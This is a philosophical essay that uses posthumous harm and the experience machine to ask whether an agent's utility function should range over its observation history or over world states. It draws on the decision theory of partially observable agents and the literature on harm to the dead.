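# Posthumous Harm and the Experience Machine as Tests of How to Formalize an Agent's Goals

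## What an agent's goals are about, and how cases can test an answer

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. It describes the agent's aims with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number so that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers. To write down such a function, one must first decide what an outcome is. It could be the stream of things the agent sees and feels, the state of the world (including the parts the agent will never see), or some mixture of the two.

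Two philosophical cases bear on that decision. People want things to happen after their deaths, when they can't find out whether those things happened. Philosophers dispute whether the failure of such a want is a posthumous harm, meaning a harm to a person from an event after their death. Many people would also refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experience they wanted while their bodies floated in a tank. Both cases suggest that some goals are about more than the agent's own experience. The philosophers who discuss these cases and the researchers who build formal models of agents have mostly worked separately, so readers of both literatures have to work out many of the links from the definitions alone.

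### The agent and its history

In the usual formal model, an agent and its environment take turns. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a standard version. At step t, the world is in a state zₜ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation xₜ, which gives partial, noisy information about that state, and then chooses an action aₜ. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The agent's history, hₜ = (x₁, a₁, …, xₜ), is everything it has seen and done so far. A trajectory, τ = (z₁, x₁, a₁, …, z_N, x_N, a_N), also includes the hidden states.

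A trajectory is the model's counterpart of a world history, which is everything that happens in the world over all time, whether or not the agent observes it. But Levine's trajectory stops at the agent's last action, so a model of wants about the time after death has to let the states continue after the observations end.

The agent acts by a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. Given a policy and a model of how the world works, every trajectory has a probability. The policy's expected utility is the sum of each trajectory's utility multiplied by its probability, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The policy can take only the history as its input, since an agent cannot act on what it has not seen. The utility function does not have to be limited in this way, which leaves open what its input should be.

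The best-known theorem about utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, leaves open what an agent's goals are about, because it starts from a set of outcomes that somebody has already chosen. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over those outcomes. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability never reverse them abruptly, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change their order. Then, as Levine states the result, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Levine gives trajectories as an example of the outcomes, and histories would satisfy the theorem equally well.

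Formal work contains both choices. Levine's utility function evaluates whole trajectories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs all computable environments by simplicity and maximizes expected reward, a number it receives with its observations. The paper replaces the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, but these functions still evaluate the history of interaction between agent and environment.

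Whether an agent's goals are about states of the world or about its observations affects what it must know to pursue them well. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, studies agents that cannot see the whole state of the world. The paper phrases goals as conditions on the real states, such as "eventually reach state s", although the agent receives only observations. As a result, Cifuentes writes, "the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it." Cifuentes finds this odd and notes that a theorist could remove the oddity by phrasing goals in observations. However, if every state produced the same observation, an agent with goals about observations could do as well as possible without knowing how its actions change the world, while an agent with goals about states would still need that knowledge because some actions make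 success more likely than others.

### Zed's three options

A person who wants something to happen after their death is in the position Cifuentes describes, because the want may come true but they will never know. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) gives the example of Zed, who wants to be cremated but whose remains are buried by other people after his death. This report adds the contract, the pill and the numbers that follow to turn Zed's wish into a decision problem.

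Zed is alive and must choose between doing nothing, buying a contract with a funeral firm, and taking a pill. Cremation is worth 10 to him. If he does nothing, he has a 30% chance of being cremated. The contract costs 2 and raises the chance to 90%. The pill costs 1 and leaves the chance at 30%, but it makes him believe he has the contract and forget taking the pill. Believing he has the contract gives him comfort worth 4, whether or not the belief is true. The prices count under any goal, because paying them leaves him less money for other things he enjoys.

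| Option | Price | Chance of cremation | Comfort | Score if the goal is cremation | Score if the goal is comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2 | 90% | 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0 |
| Pill | 1 | 30% | 4 | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

If his goal is about cremation, the contract ranks first and the pill last, because the pill costs money and changes nothing about his remains. The pill ranks first if his goal is about comfort, because it gives him the same feeling at half the price.

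The cremation column uses Zed's probabilities at the moment of choice, because he knows then that the pill will make his later estimate wrong. After taking it, he will put the chance of cremation at 90%, which would give the pill a value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, more than the contract. An agent that wants to be cremated, rather than to believe it will be, has no reason to take a pill that changes only the belief.

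The pill also shows the difference between Zed's history and his memory. Taking the pill is one of his actions, so it stays in his history even though he forgets it. A utility function of his full history could therefore assign lower utility because he took the pill, while a function of only what he feels afterwards could not. Now suppose two world histories agree in every detail up to Zed's death and differ only in whether his survivors burn or bury the body. Any function of his history or his feelings gives both the same number, but a world-state utility, whose input is the state or history of the world, can give one of them 10 and the other 0.

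*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. AIXI resembles Alexei, but Zed is like Emmy because a chemical can alter his memory, he will die, and his survivors will burn or bury his body. The simple turn-taking model has no natural place for an action that edits the agent's memory. It can still be used to state the problem, since the utility function's input has to be decided for Emmy as much as for Alexei.

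A theorist could settle the question by stipulating that only experiences count as inputs. Economists have done something similar, according to *Objects of revealed preference*, an essay on how to infer utilities from choices. If you take an apple and leave a banana, you may prefer apples, or you may want to leave the banana for a friend. Economists often avoid this ambiguity by letting people value only bundles of goods, but according to the essay, the resulting utility functions misrepresent people who care about anything else. The same objection applies to Zed's case, because if only experiences count, nobody can write down the ranking that puts the contract at 7 for the sake of the cremation itself.

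### Wanting, benefit and reasons

So far the example concerns only what Zed wants. Whether cremation would be good for him and what his survivors have reason to do are separate questions.

According to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain are ultimately good or bad for a person, burial cannot harm Zed, because he is no longer there to feel anything. According to desire satisfactionism, the theory that unfulfilled desires are bad in themselves for the person who has them, burial does harm him, at least if the theory puts no limits on which desires count. Supporters of the two theories can still agree about what Zed wanted while disagreeing about whether burial is bad for him.

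A hedonist can also coherently write a will. She wants her niece to have the house and pays a lawyer to arrange it, even though she expects neither to feel anything when the niece moves in nor to benefit from it. Hedonism in this sense is a theory of well-being. Psychological hedonism is a different doctrine, which holds that people only ever want pleasure. Her will is some evidence against it, though a defender could reply that she is paying for peace of mind today.

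On some theories, an event can also be bad for a person who did not care about it. Heathwood describes an actor who dies believing that a certain director will win an Oscar the following year, and the director loses. If a theory counts false belief as bad for people whatever they want, the loss adds something bad to the actor's life even if he did not care who won.

People can have a reason to follow a dead person's wishes even if ignoring them would not harm him. Most people think Zed's survivors have at least some reason to cremate him, and Heathwood lists explanations that do not require burial to harm him: it might violate his rights, break a promise, or dispose of his property without his consent. The mere fact that he wished otherwise might also give them a reason. Heathwood reports that Ernest Partridge accepted that we can wrong the dead but denied that we can harm them.

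These distinctions determine what the case of Zed can prove. If a utility function is supposed to describe what Zed is trying to bring about, his wish to be cremated is evidence by itself. A function that assigns cremation and burial the same value leaves out part of his aim, whether or not posthumous harm exists. The claim that burial would harm him is needed when the function is supposed to measure how well his life goes, for instance so that a planner can add his welfare to other people's. Arguing that goals must be about experience because the dead cannot be harmed confuses these two uses. So does inferring from the wish alone that burial would harm Zed, since that inference also needs a theory of well-being.

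### Testing a theory against judgments

Using Zed as evidence means letting a judgment about a case count against a general theory. This procedure is usually called reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces the standard account to John Rawls. It begins with considered judgments, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain from the answer. Someone who sells funeral contracts, for example, is badly placed to judge Zed's options. The person then looks for principles that fit and explain the judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either, and keeps adjusting them until they agree. In the wide form of the method, which Rawls favoured, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from other fields.

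Given the numbers above, the theory that all goals are about experience implies that Zed should buy the pill. If on reflection you judge that a man who wants cremation makes a mistake by buying it, you can drop or restrict the theory. You can also keep the theory and revise the judgment, perhaps because you come to think that Zed's goal all along was to stop worrying.

Philosophers have responded to posthumous harm in two ways. Heathwood cites Ben Bramble, who argues for hedonism partly because it rules out such harm, and Mark Overvold, who kept a desire theory but counted only desires for events that can occur only while the person exists. Under that restriction, burial no longer harms Zed. Heathwood concludes that the plan of first finding the true theory of well-being, then using it to decide whether the dead can be harmed, "may be something of a mirage", because our judgment about the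 dead is part of what we need to find the theory.

If verdicts help to choose the theory, a theory can look well supported merely because somebody built it to fit them. One safeguard is the independence constraint (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term), on which a background theory supports a principle only if the theory rests on judgments other than the ones the principle was meant to fit. Suppose someone defends world-state utility by appeal to a theory of rational action, and the only ground for that theory is the verdict that Zed should sign the contract. The theory then gives world-state utility no support beyond what the verdict already gave it.

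The judgments themselves may also be wrong. The encyclopedia cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, is more confident, and reads recent experiments as mostly finding that philosophers and lay people give the same verdicts. But they could agree and still be wrong, since everyone may be relying on the same fallible mental shortcut. Even if each of twenty verdicts is 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 36%.

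A theory that fits every verdict will therefore probably fit some mistakes. Williamson illustrates the danger with curve fitting. Given n measurements of one quantity against another, there is always a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through all of them, including the faulty ones. When new measurements arrive, the old curve almost certainly misses them, and the curve that replaces it may swing even more wildly. Scientists call this overfitting, and they prefer a simpler curve that misses some points, partly because a faulty measurement then stands out.

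Zed's case shows that two adjustable weights are enough to fit any verdict. If a theorist counts both of his concerns, with weight a on cremation and weight b on comfort, the contract scores 9a + 4b − 2, the pill 3a + 4b − 1, and doing nothing 3a. Some choice of non-negative weights produces each of the six possible strict orders of these options. For example, a = 1 and b = 1 give contract, pill, nothing, while a = 0 and b = 0.3 give pill, nothing, contract. If the theorist sets the weights after hearing the verdict, matching it is therefore no evidence for the theory.

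In *Moral Overfitting* (2025), Powers finds the same fault in ethics, using an example from Kant. Kant's principle that we must treat persons as ends does not distinguish between men and women, and it seems to imply that the unequal marriages of his time were wrong. Adding a clause about the superiority of husbands makes those marriages acceptable. The clause makes the theory fit what Kant's contemporaries believed, but it also removes the conflict that might have shown they were wrong.

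Powers doubts that the scientific remedies transfer easily. Ethicists may have too few good verdicts to set some aside for testing. Simplicity can break ties between theories, but it is hard to say when two moral theories are otherwise equal. Nobody can check by observation whether Zed ought to sign, as a forecaster can check a prediction by looking at the sky. Powers would rather put requirements on which cases a theory has to fit. Cases of different kinds still give some protection if the theorist keeps the same weights across them. Someone who picks a and b to get Zed right must then accept what those weights imply about the experience machine.

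## Whether events after death can harm the person who died

Zed wanted to be cremated, but other people buried him. A complete theory of well-being would tell us whether that was bad for him, but philosophers don't agree on one, so they have looked for arguments that start from less. Heathwood sets out what he considers the most important argument for posthumous harm:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on their experience.
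2. If that is possible, an event that occurs after someone's death can also be bad for them.
3. So an event that occurs after someone's death can be bad for them.

Heathwood calls this the argument from unfelt harm. He finds a hint of it in Aristotle, who reported a common opinion that good and evil exist for a dead man as much as for a living man who is unaware of them.

The premises use "bad for" because "harm" may be too narrow. Fred Feldman suspected that nobody can harm a person who no longer exists, but thought that something bad for that person might still happen. The debate also assumes that people stop existing when they die. If Zed survived as a spirit, watching his burial could upset him in the ordinary way.

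### Harm that nobody feels

Anyone who denies that unfelt harm is possible accepts the Experience Requirement, the claim that an event can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. Here, an event affects someone's experience if the experience would have been different without it. The claim has some appeal, and Shelly Kagan once asked how something could benefit a person if it never "touches" her.

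Thomas Nagel gives the counterexample of a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. He never finds out, and nothing they do changes how he feels. Kagan developed this into the case of the deceived businessman, whose wife secretly cheats on him. Many people judge that such a man's life is going worse than he thinks, and many judge a life of false experiences in Nozick's machine similarly.

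*Primum Non Nocere Mortuis* (Dees 2019) restates another of Nagel's arguments. A man who discovers the betrayal is unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, and not the reverse. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, he should wish that his friends had kept up the pretence, but he actually wishes that they had been loyal.

Some defenders of the Experience Requirement loosen it. Harry Silverstein holds that the betrayal is bad for the man because he could have discovered it, but John Martin Fischer replies with cases in which discovery is impossible and the betrayal seems just as bad. James Stacey Taylor holds that the betrayal is bad for the man because he would have lived differently had he known. Dees objects that this makes harm far too common. On Taylor's account, a schoolfriend who secretly liked Dees would have harmed him by keeping quiet, since he would have acted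 differently if she had told him.

A bolder reply separates harm from wrongdoing. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, says that a wife who cheats undetected wrongs her husband without harming him. On this view, readers of Nagel's story are right that somebody has behaved badly but mistake the wrong for a harm. But this reply does not cover cases without a wrongdoer. George Pitcher, whose 1984 paper shaped the later debate, thought that a father suffers a misfortune as soon as his son dies, even if the news never reaches him. Nobody need have wronged the father. A defender of the Experience Requirement has to say that the death is terrible for the son and contrary to what the father wants, but not bad for the father. That position is consistent but harder to accept than the claim that an undetected affair wrongs the husband without harming him.

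The Experience Requirement is also weaker than the claim that only experience matters. Suppose the affair makes the businessman's wife ten minutes late one evening, and he notices. The affair has now affected his experience, so under the Requirement it can be bad for him to any degree. Someone who thinks that only experience matters must hold that if two people's experiences are exactly alike, their lives are equally good for them.

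### The missing subject

Joel Feinberg observed that the law rarely treats the dead as having interests that defamation could harm, and he suspected that it follows the maxim that people can't be harmed by what they never learn. If that maxim were the only obstacle to posthumous harm, the businessman's case would remove it. But Epicurus gave two reasons for thinking that death is nothing to us. The first, quoted in *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* (2022), is that "every good and every evil lies in sensation", which death ends. The second, which does not concern experience, is that while we exist, death has not come, and when it has come, we do not exist.

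The point about existence also applies to posthumous events, because Zed no longer exists when the burial takes place, whereas the businessman is alive when his wife cheats on him. Philosophers express this worry as the Existence Requirement, which says that an event can be intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if that person exists at that time. "Intrinsically" means in itself, apart from its effects. Without that word the principle would be false. If a company dumps toxic waste near the future home of Jules, who is born two years later, the dumping may harm him by later making him ill, even though he did not yet exist when it happened.

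A person can therefore accept unfelt harm and still deny posthumous harm. A defender of the second premise must say what is bad about the burial and either identify a time when it was bad for Zed or explain why no such time is needed.

### Frustrated desires

The most common explanation is the desire-frustration account, the view that a posthumous event harms a person when and because it frustrates a desire the person had. A desire is satisfied if what the person wanted happens and frustrated if it doesn't, whether or not the person finds out. The businessman wanted a faithful wife and Zed wanted to be cremated, so the account explains both harms the same way. Pitcher, Feinberg, Steven Luper and David Boonin all defend versions of it. Its supporters need only hold that frustrated desires are one of the things that are bad for people, not that well-being depends entirely on whether desires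 are satisfied or frustrated.

According to Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, Boonin reaches the account by arguing that unfelt harm is possible, that it is possible only if frustrating a person's desire harms that person, and that an act can frustrate a desire after the person has died. The second claim is open to challenge, since honest relationships might be good for the businessman whatever he wants. Chan points out that this objection would not help someone who denies posthumous harm, because if an objective good explains the businessman's case, a parallel argument can use that good in place of desire.

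Ott (2012), in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, objects that, under Pitcher's definition, a teacher who grades fairly harms a student who wanted a better mark. A defender of the definition can accept this, because a fair failing mark may be bad for the student and still be the right mark to give.

Two cases in Scarre (2013), *The vulnerability of the dead*, are harder to reconcile. In one, King Priam of Troy dies believing that his city and family are safe, while the Greek fleet is still at sea. Scarre thinks the destruction of Troy is still a misfortune for him, and that in one respect dying early was worse, because he died deluded. In the other, a painter named Vin Gough craves critics' approval, never gets it, and dies poor and convinced that he has failed. Years later the critics call his pictures masterpieces. The account implies that their praise was good for him, but Scarre admits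 that saying so sounds strained.

Scarre's solution is that well-being has a felt part and a part that depends on what a person achieves, and that each story draws attention to a different part. A painter who ignored living critics and worked for posterity would be a more convincing beneficiary. Scarre's solution fits both verdicts, but a theorist who can shift the emphasis from story to story can fit almost any pair. It would be simpler to say that fame benefits Vin Gough, but that the benefit is small compared with his decades of misery.

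### When the harm happens

"When was the burial bad for Zed?" can mean either when it is true that the burial was bad for him or at which times it was bad for him. Luper (2007), in *Mortal Harm*, shows the difference with a stubbed toe. If stubbing your toe yesterday was bad for you, then it is always true that it was bad for you, but it was bad for you only while the toe hurt. The timing problem is about the second meaning, so "always" in the first sense doesn't answer it.

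Supporters of the desire-frustration account have two simple answers about when the harm occurs. On the Time-of-Object View, it occurs when the thing the person wanted should have happened, so Zed is harmed at his burial, when he no longer exists. On the Time-of-Desire View, it occurs while the person has the desire, so Zed is harmed while he is alive, by his later burial.

Both views also have counterintuitive implications for living people. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that they played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won it, but they lost. The Time-of-Object View implies that the loss was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball. The Time-of-Desire View avoids that result, but it implies that people who want something to happen next year may already be benefiting from it. People don't usually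 think they have got what they want before it happens.

Opponents argue that if posthumous events harm people, the harm must occur either after death or before it. Harm after death violates the Existence Requirement, while harm before death seems to require backward causation, with a burial on Friday causing something to go wrong for Zed on Monday. They conclude that there is no posthumous harm.

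Luper has a further reason to deny that people are harmed while they are dead. He calls a creature "responsive" at a time if its well-being could rise or fall at that time. On a hedonist theory, this requires the capacity for pleasure or pain; on a desire theory, the capacity for desires; and on an objective theory, the capacity for goods such as friendship or knowledge. Lacking friends isn't bad for a shoe, because a shoe could never have any. The dead have lost all these capacities, so Luper holds that nothing can be bad for them while they are dead and concludes that the harm occurs before death.

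Most defenders of the desire-frustration account agree with Luper, so they must answer the charge of backward causation. Heathwood illustrates the standard answer with a smoker called Mia, who finishes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. Smoking it makes her announcement false, but changes nothing about the earlier cigarette or her lungs at the time. This is backward truth-making, in which a later event makes an earlier claim true or false without causing anything in the past.

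The same reasoning applies to Zed, who wanted to be cremated but was buried. His burial makes it true that, while he was alive, he had a desire that would be frustrated. If having such a desire is bad for a person while he has it, then Zed was worse off in this respect during his life, although nobody knew it yet. Feinberg said that this was true all along and that the later event only made it apparent.

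Taylor accepts that backward truth-making is usually unproblematic but wants proof that harm can work this way. Heathwood replies that the last step merely applies a general principle about frustrated desires to a fact that both sides accept. This answers the charge of backward causation, but the argument still depends on the principle, which Walter Glannon rejects. For Glannon, as Scarre quotes him, harm is a real change for the worse in a person's body or mind, and a logical relation between a wish and a later event is not such a change. The cigarette example is unlikely to change anyone's mind about the businessman, because people who already think that the secret affair harms him have little reason to accept Glannon's condition, and people who accept it will deny both harms.

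Hauskeller objects that Pitcher's view leaves only one possible future. In Pitcher's example, if the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, Reagan would already have been the penultimate president while in office. Hauskeller thinks this could have been true at the time only if no president could have followed Reagan's successor, and Ott likewise thinks the view needs determinism. But something that will happen need not be inevitable. If Mia will smoke again, it is true today that she will, but she can still refrain. If she were going to refrain, it would instead be true today that she won't smoke again. Some philosophers deny that there are any truths yet about undecided events. Heathwood notes that they can say Zed's desire became frustrated only at the burial, which may sound odd but involves no backward causation.

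Ott makes a better objection using the example of identical twins, White and Black, who are equally healthy at birth in 1960. In 2015 a gardening accident will paralyse White. If future frustrations make a person worse off from birth, White is already worse off than Black as a newborn, which Ott finds absurd. The Time-of-Desire View does not quite imply this, because a newborn has no desires about 2015. But suppose both women, at thirty, want to be able to walk in old age. The view then implies that White is worse off than Black at thirty, although their lives at that age are indistinguishable. A defender can add that most of the harm of paralysis comes after the accident, but cannot avoid this implication.

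### Harm that does not depend on what the person wanted

Objective accounts explain posthumous harm without appealing to desires. Aristotle counted dishonour and the misfortunes of one's children as bad for a person, without requiring that the person mind them. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that degradation is bad in itself for its victim. In an example of hers that Heathwood reports, a woman is sexually abused while in a coma, and the act degrades her even though she feels nothing. Levenbook argues that the same abuse of a corpse degrades the person who died. In the abstract of *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013), she says that her case is incomplete, because it removes one obstacle to posthumous harm without showing that everything needed for harm is present.

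These accounts sometimes disagree with the desire-frustration account. Throwing Zed's body into a ditch would presumably degrade him even if he had never cared about his remains. A dignified burial probably would not, so a theorist who counts only degradation as harm has no obvious reason to say that the burial harmed him.

The usual complaint against objective accounts is that they alienate people from their own good. Peter Railton argued that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with something the person would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Otherwise, he wrote, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Suppose a woman sincerely doesn't care what anyone says about her after her death. If mockery at her funeral is still bad for her, her good depends on something she doesn't care about. Supporters of objective accounts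 can reject Railton's condition, and the woman in the coma gives them some reason to, since the abuse seems bad for her whatever her attitudes. But a clean test case is hard to find, because almost anyone would object to such treatment.

On these accounts, it is also harder to say when the harm occurs. A desire theorist can place it at the time of the desire, but the woman who doesn't care has no such desire. The natural answer for mockery during her life is that it harms her when it happens, but for mockery after her death, that answer violates the Existence Requirement.

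### Harm at no time, and substitutes for the dead

A philosopher can avoid the dilemma by denying that the harm has a date. Nagel suggested that although a person exists at particular places and times, the good and bad things that happen to them need not. Heathwood considers three versions of this idea. The first says that no harm has a date, but a headache is obviously bad for you while you have it. The second says that only unfelt, objective harms lack dates. This implies that mocking a living person behind their back harms them at no time, although the obvious answer seems to be that it harms them during the mockery. The third says that only posthumous harms of this kind lack dates. This is coherent, but Heathwood calls it "dubiously ad hoc" because its only purpose seems to be to escape the objection.

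Other philosophers have proposed that something survives death and suffers the harm. In the 1970s Feinberg said that the true victims were the person's interests, but he withdrew the claim in 1984 because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling describes a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists. Christopher Frugé once proposed that people continue after death as abstract objects. Neither a Human Subject nor an abstract object has a mind, so it is unclear how anything could be bad for it, or why Zed should care what happens to it.

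It is more plausible that events after a person's death can still add to their life, in the sense of what a biographer writes about. Dees compares a life to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, which a man damaged with a hammer in 1972, four centuries after the sculptor's death. Dees distinguishes a person's well-being, which depends on moment-to-moment experience, from the value of their life as a whole, and thinks later events can damage only the second. Raymond Belliotti also thinks posthumous events can lower the value of a life, but concludes that they do not strictly harm the person. On both views, such events do not affect Zed's moment-to-moment well-being. The two views are similar, and may disagree mostly about the word "harm".

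The last option is to give up the Existence Requirement. Harriet Baber does this, and Frugé now prefers it to abstract objects. They hold that the burial is bad for Zed after his death even though he no longer exists in any form. This avoids positing extra entities, but they still have to explain why Zed can be badly off after death when Luper's shoe can never be badly off.

### The case against posthumous harm

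Philosophers who deny posthumous harm do not all hold the same theory of well-being. Ernest Partridge and Joan Callahan argue that interests need someone to have them. On their view, Zed's interest in being cremated ends when he dies, so burying him cannot set it back. Christopher Belshaw thinks that harm concerns a person's internal condition. As Scarre reports, Belshaw grants that a scientist may have an interest in a cure for lung cancer, but denies that a cure found after the scientist's death could be in the scientist's interests. Taylor and Bramble are hedonists. Bramble counts the impossibility of posthumous harm in hedonism's favour. In effect, he reverses the argument from unfelt harm, reasoning that since nothing can harm the dead, a view that counts unfelt frustrations as harms must be mistaken.

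Callahan also objects that if the harm occurs before death, a negligent undertaker is to blame before doing anything wrong. Belliotti replies that blame can begin when the undertaker acts, even if the harm that the act explains occurs earlier.

A stronger argument against posthumous harm comes from the consequences of accepting it. Hauskeller imagines writing a masterpiece that burns after his death. Two centuries later someone publishes a hidden copy and he becomes famous, and eight centuries after that everyone has forgotten him. If he cared about lasting fame, his life would seem to be bad, then good, then bad again, and its value would never be settled. Feinberg could answer that the full course of events fixed its value all along and only our opinion changes. Even so, a life's value could depend on events a million years later, which Hauskeller finds very hard to believe.

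Ott adds that the dead are numerous and their wishes rarely expire. Suppose Mrs White devoted her life to a laundromat. After her death, a customer who knows nothing about her switches to a competitor, and the business closes. On Pitcher's view, that customer has helped to harm her. If the interests of all the dead count, it is hard to do anything significant without harming some of them. But the living also want incompatible things, and a shopkeeper's wish for customers does not oblige anyone to shop there. Ott's argument shows that a frustrated wish cannot always create a strong duty, but the frustration may still be bad for the person who had the wish.

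People who deny that the dead can be harmed must also explain why we should honor wills and deathbed promises. Partridge, Callahan and Taylor say that these practices serve the living, who can plan with confidence if they expect others to carry out their instructions. Dees doubts that this explains every case. He describes a man, Tyrone, who dies at 27 after showing little enthusiasm for having children, and whose mother orders doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can have a grandchild. Almost nobody has expectations about such cases, so ignoring Tyrone's attitude wouldn't undermine an established practice. If ignoring it still seems wrong for his sake, the benefit to the living is not the whole explanation, although rights or respect might explain the wrong without assuming that he was harmed.

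Ott accepts that a promise to read a poem at Jane's funeral lapses when Jane dies. He compares it to a promise to mow a friend's lawn over the summer, which lapses if the friend sells the house. But the friend has changed his plans and no longer wants the lawn mowed, while Jane asked for something that could happen only after her death. If death cancels the promise, nobody could ever have been bound to keep it, a conclusion that few people will accept as easily as Ott does.

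Luper (2004), in *Posthumous Harm*, lists another supposed problem with denying posthumous harm, that it would make it irrational to care how our reputations or projects fare after we die. That follows only if it is irrational to want anything that would not benefit us. But the hedonist who leaves her house to her niece can rationally want the gift for the niece's sake.

Someone can deny posthumous harm without accepting Epicurus's view that death can't harm the person who dies. *Epicureanism and euthanasia* (2024) argues that if his reasoning shows death can't harm people, it also shows that death can't benefit a patient in unbearable pain. A hedonist can avoid this conclusion by comparing whole lives, so that death is bad for someone who would otherwise have had more happiness and good for someone who would otherwise have had only more pain. Burying Zed doesn't change how much pleasure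 or pain his life contains, so the hedonist can still deny that it harms him.

### What people judge

Philosophers also disagree about what most people think. Heathwood's impression is that most people deny that events after death can benefit or harm the dead. Belshaw, in *Posthumous harms*, thinks many people believe in such harms.

The most direct evidence is a study by Rozin and Stellar (2009), *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*. They asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 18 short life stories from 0 to 100. Two of the lives appeared twice, once ending at death and once with a reversal of fortune afterwards. In the shorter version of one, Alex discovers a drug and wins praise until he dies. The longer version adds that people find the drug causes birth defects. In the shorter version of the other, Jose, a political activist, dies in prison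 after decades in terrible conditions. The longer version adds that his country honours him as a hero.

| Life | Rating | Story ends at death | Story includes later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, drug discoverer | How good the life is | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex, drug discoverer | Total happiness in it | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Jose, political prisoner | How good the life is | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| Jose, political prisoner | Total happiness in it | 30.0 | 38.8 |

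These shifts are large, and in a second study Rozin and Stellar found that they did not arise simply because the longer stories were more engaging. But the shifts do not show that the students believed in posthumous harm. The question was "For you personally, how good is this life?", which a student could answer by judging how admirable or worthwhile the life was, rather than how good it was for Alex or Jose. The happiness ratings are another reason for caution, because Jose's rose by almost nine points even though honours after his death cannot have made him happier in prison. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the ending may have influenced every rating, or that students found it hard to ignore what the character didn't know.

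Alex's story has another flaw as a test. The drug was in use for decades before he died, so it had probably been causing birth defects during his lifetime, and only the discovery came after his death. A student could therefore rate his life lower because of a failure that happened while he was alive, even though he never knew about it. Jose's recognition does come after his death. The study found almost no correlation between these effects and how religious the students were, but it did not measure belief in an afterlife, so some students may have imagined Jose enjoying his fame.

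Such imagining may be common. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* reports research by Ward and colleagues. Ward suggests that when people sense a wrong, they feel that "someone must be there to receive that wrong." People who say that a corpse has been harmed may therefore be picturing a victim with a mind, which is not what a defender of the Time-of-Desire View means.

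More researchers have studied unfelt harm to the living. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that ordinary judgments about whether someone is "happy", "doing well" or has a "good life" depended far more on the person's state of mind than on their circumstances. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, describes two of the experiments, which used a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after learning of the deception, and both sets of ratings depended mostly on his cheerfulness. Circumstances mattered more for "doing well" and "good life" than for "happy". In Kneer and Haybron's later experiments, which paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind, circumstances had a smaller but still sizeable effect.

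Bronsteen and colleagues ran their own studies, asking how well a life went for the person who lived it. In one, they described a painter and varied his happiness, his success, and whether he had wanted to be a painter. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect.

So ordinary judgment gives some support to the idea of unfelt harm, but less than readers of Nagel might expect. People seem to treat experience as the largest part of well-being, but not all of it. None of these studies directly measured whether people think a posthumous event was bad for the person who died, so Heathwood's impression remains untested.

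### Whether a person's good can depend on facts outside their history

A person's history contains only what that person does and observes. So we can compare the positions above by asking whether two lives with the same history could differ in how good they are for the person living them. The table applies each position to the businessman whose wife has a secret affair and to Zed.

| Position | Can the affair be bad for the businessman? | Can the burial be bad for Zed? | Facts outside the history that can matter |
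|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism (Bramble, Taylor) | No | No | None, if the history includes everything felt |
| Harm as internal change (Belshaw, Glannon) | No | No | At most, unnoticed changes in the person's own body or mind |
| Unfelt harm, but only while the person exists | Yes | No | Facts about the rest of the world until death |
| Desire frustration (Pitcher, Feinberg, Luper, Boonin) | Yes, if he wanted a faithful wife | Yes | Whatever the person's desires were about, at any time |
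| Objective harm (Aristotle, Levenbook) | Yes, if betrayal is on the list | Only if it degrades or dishonours him, or the list includes ignored wishes | Whatever is on the list, wanted or not |
| Damage to the life (Dees, Belliotti) | His life can be worse | His life can be worse | Facts at any time, for the value of the life but not for felt well-being |

The businessman's case is enough to decide whether a person's good depends only on their history of actions and observations. Imagine two world histories in which he does and observes the same things, but his wife is faithful in only one. If his life goes better in that one, no function of his actions and observations can measure his welfare, whether or not the dead can be harmed. Zed's case determines how much of the world history the function must take as input. A trajectory that stops at the person's last action can include the affair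 among its hidden states but not the burial, which happens later.

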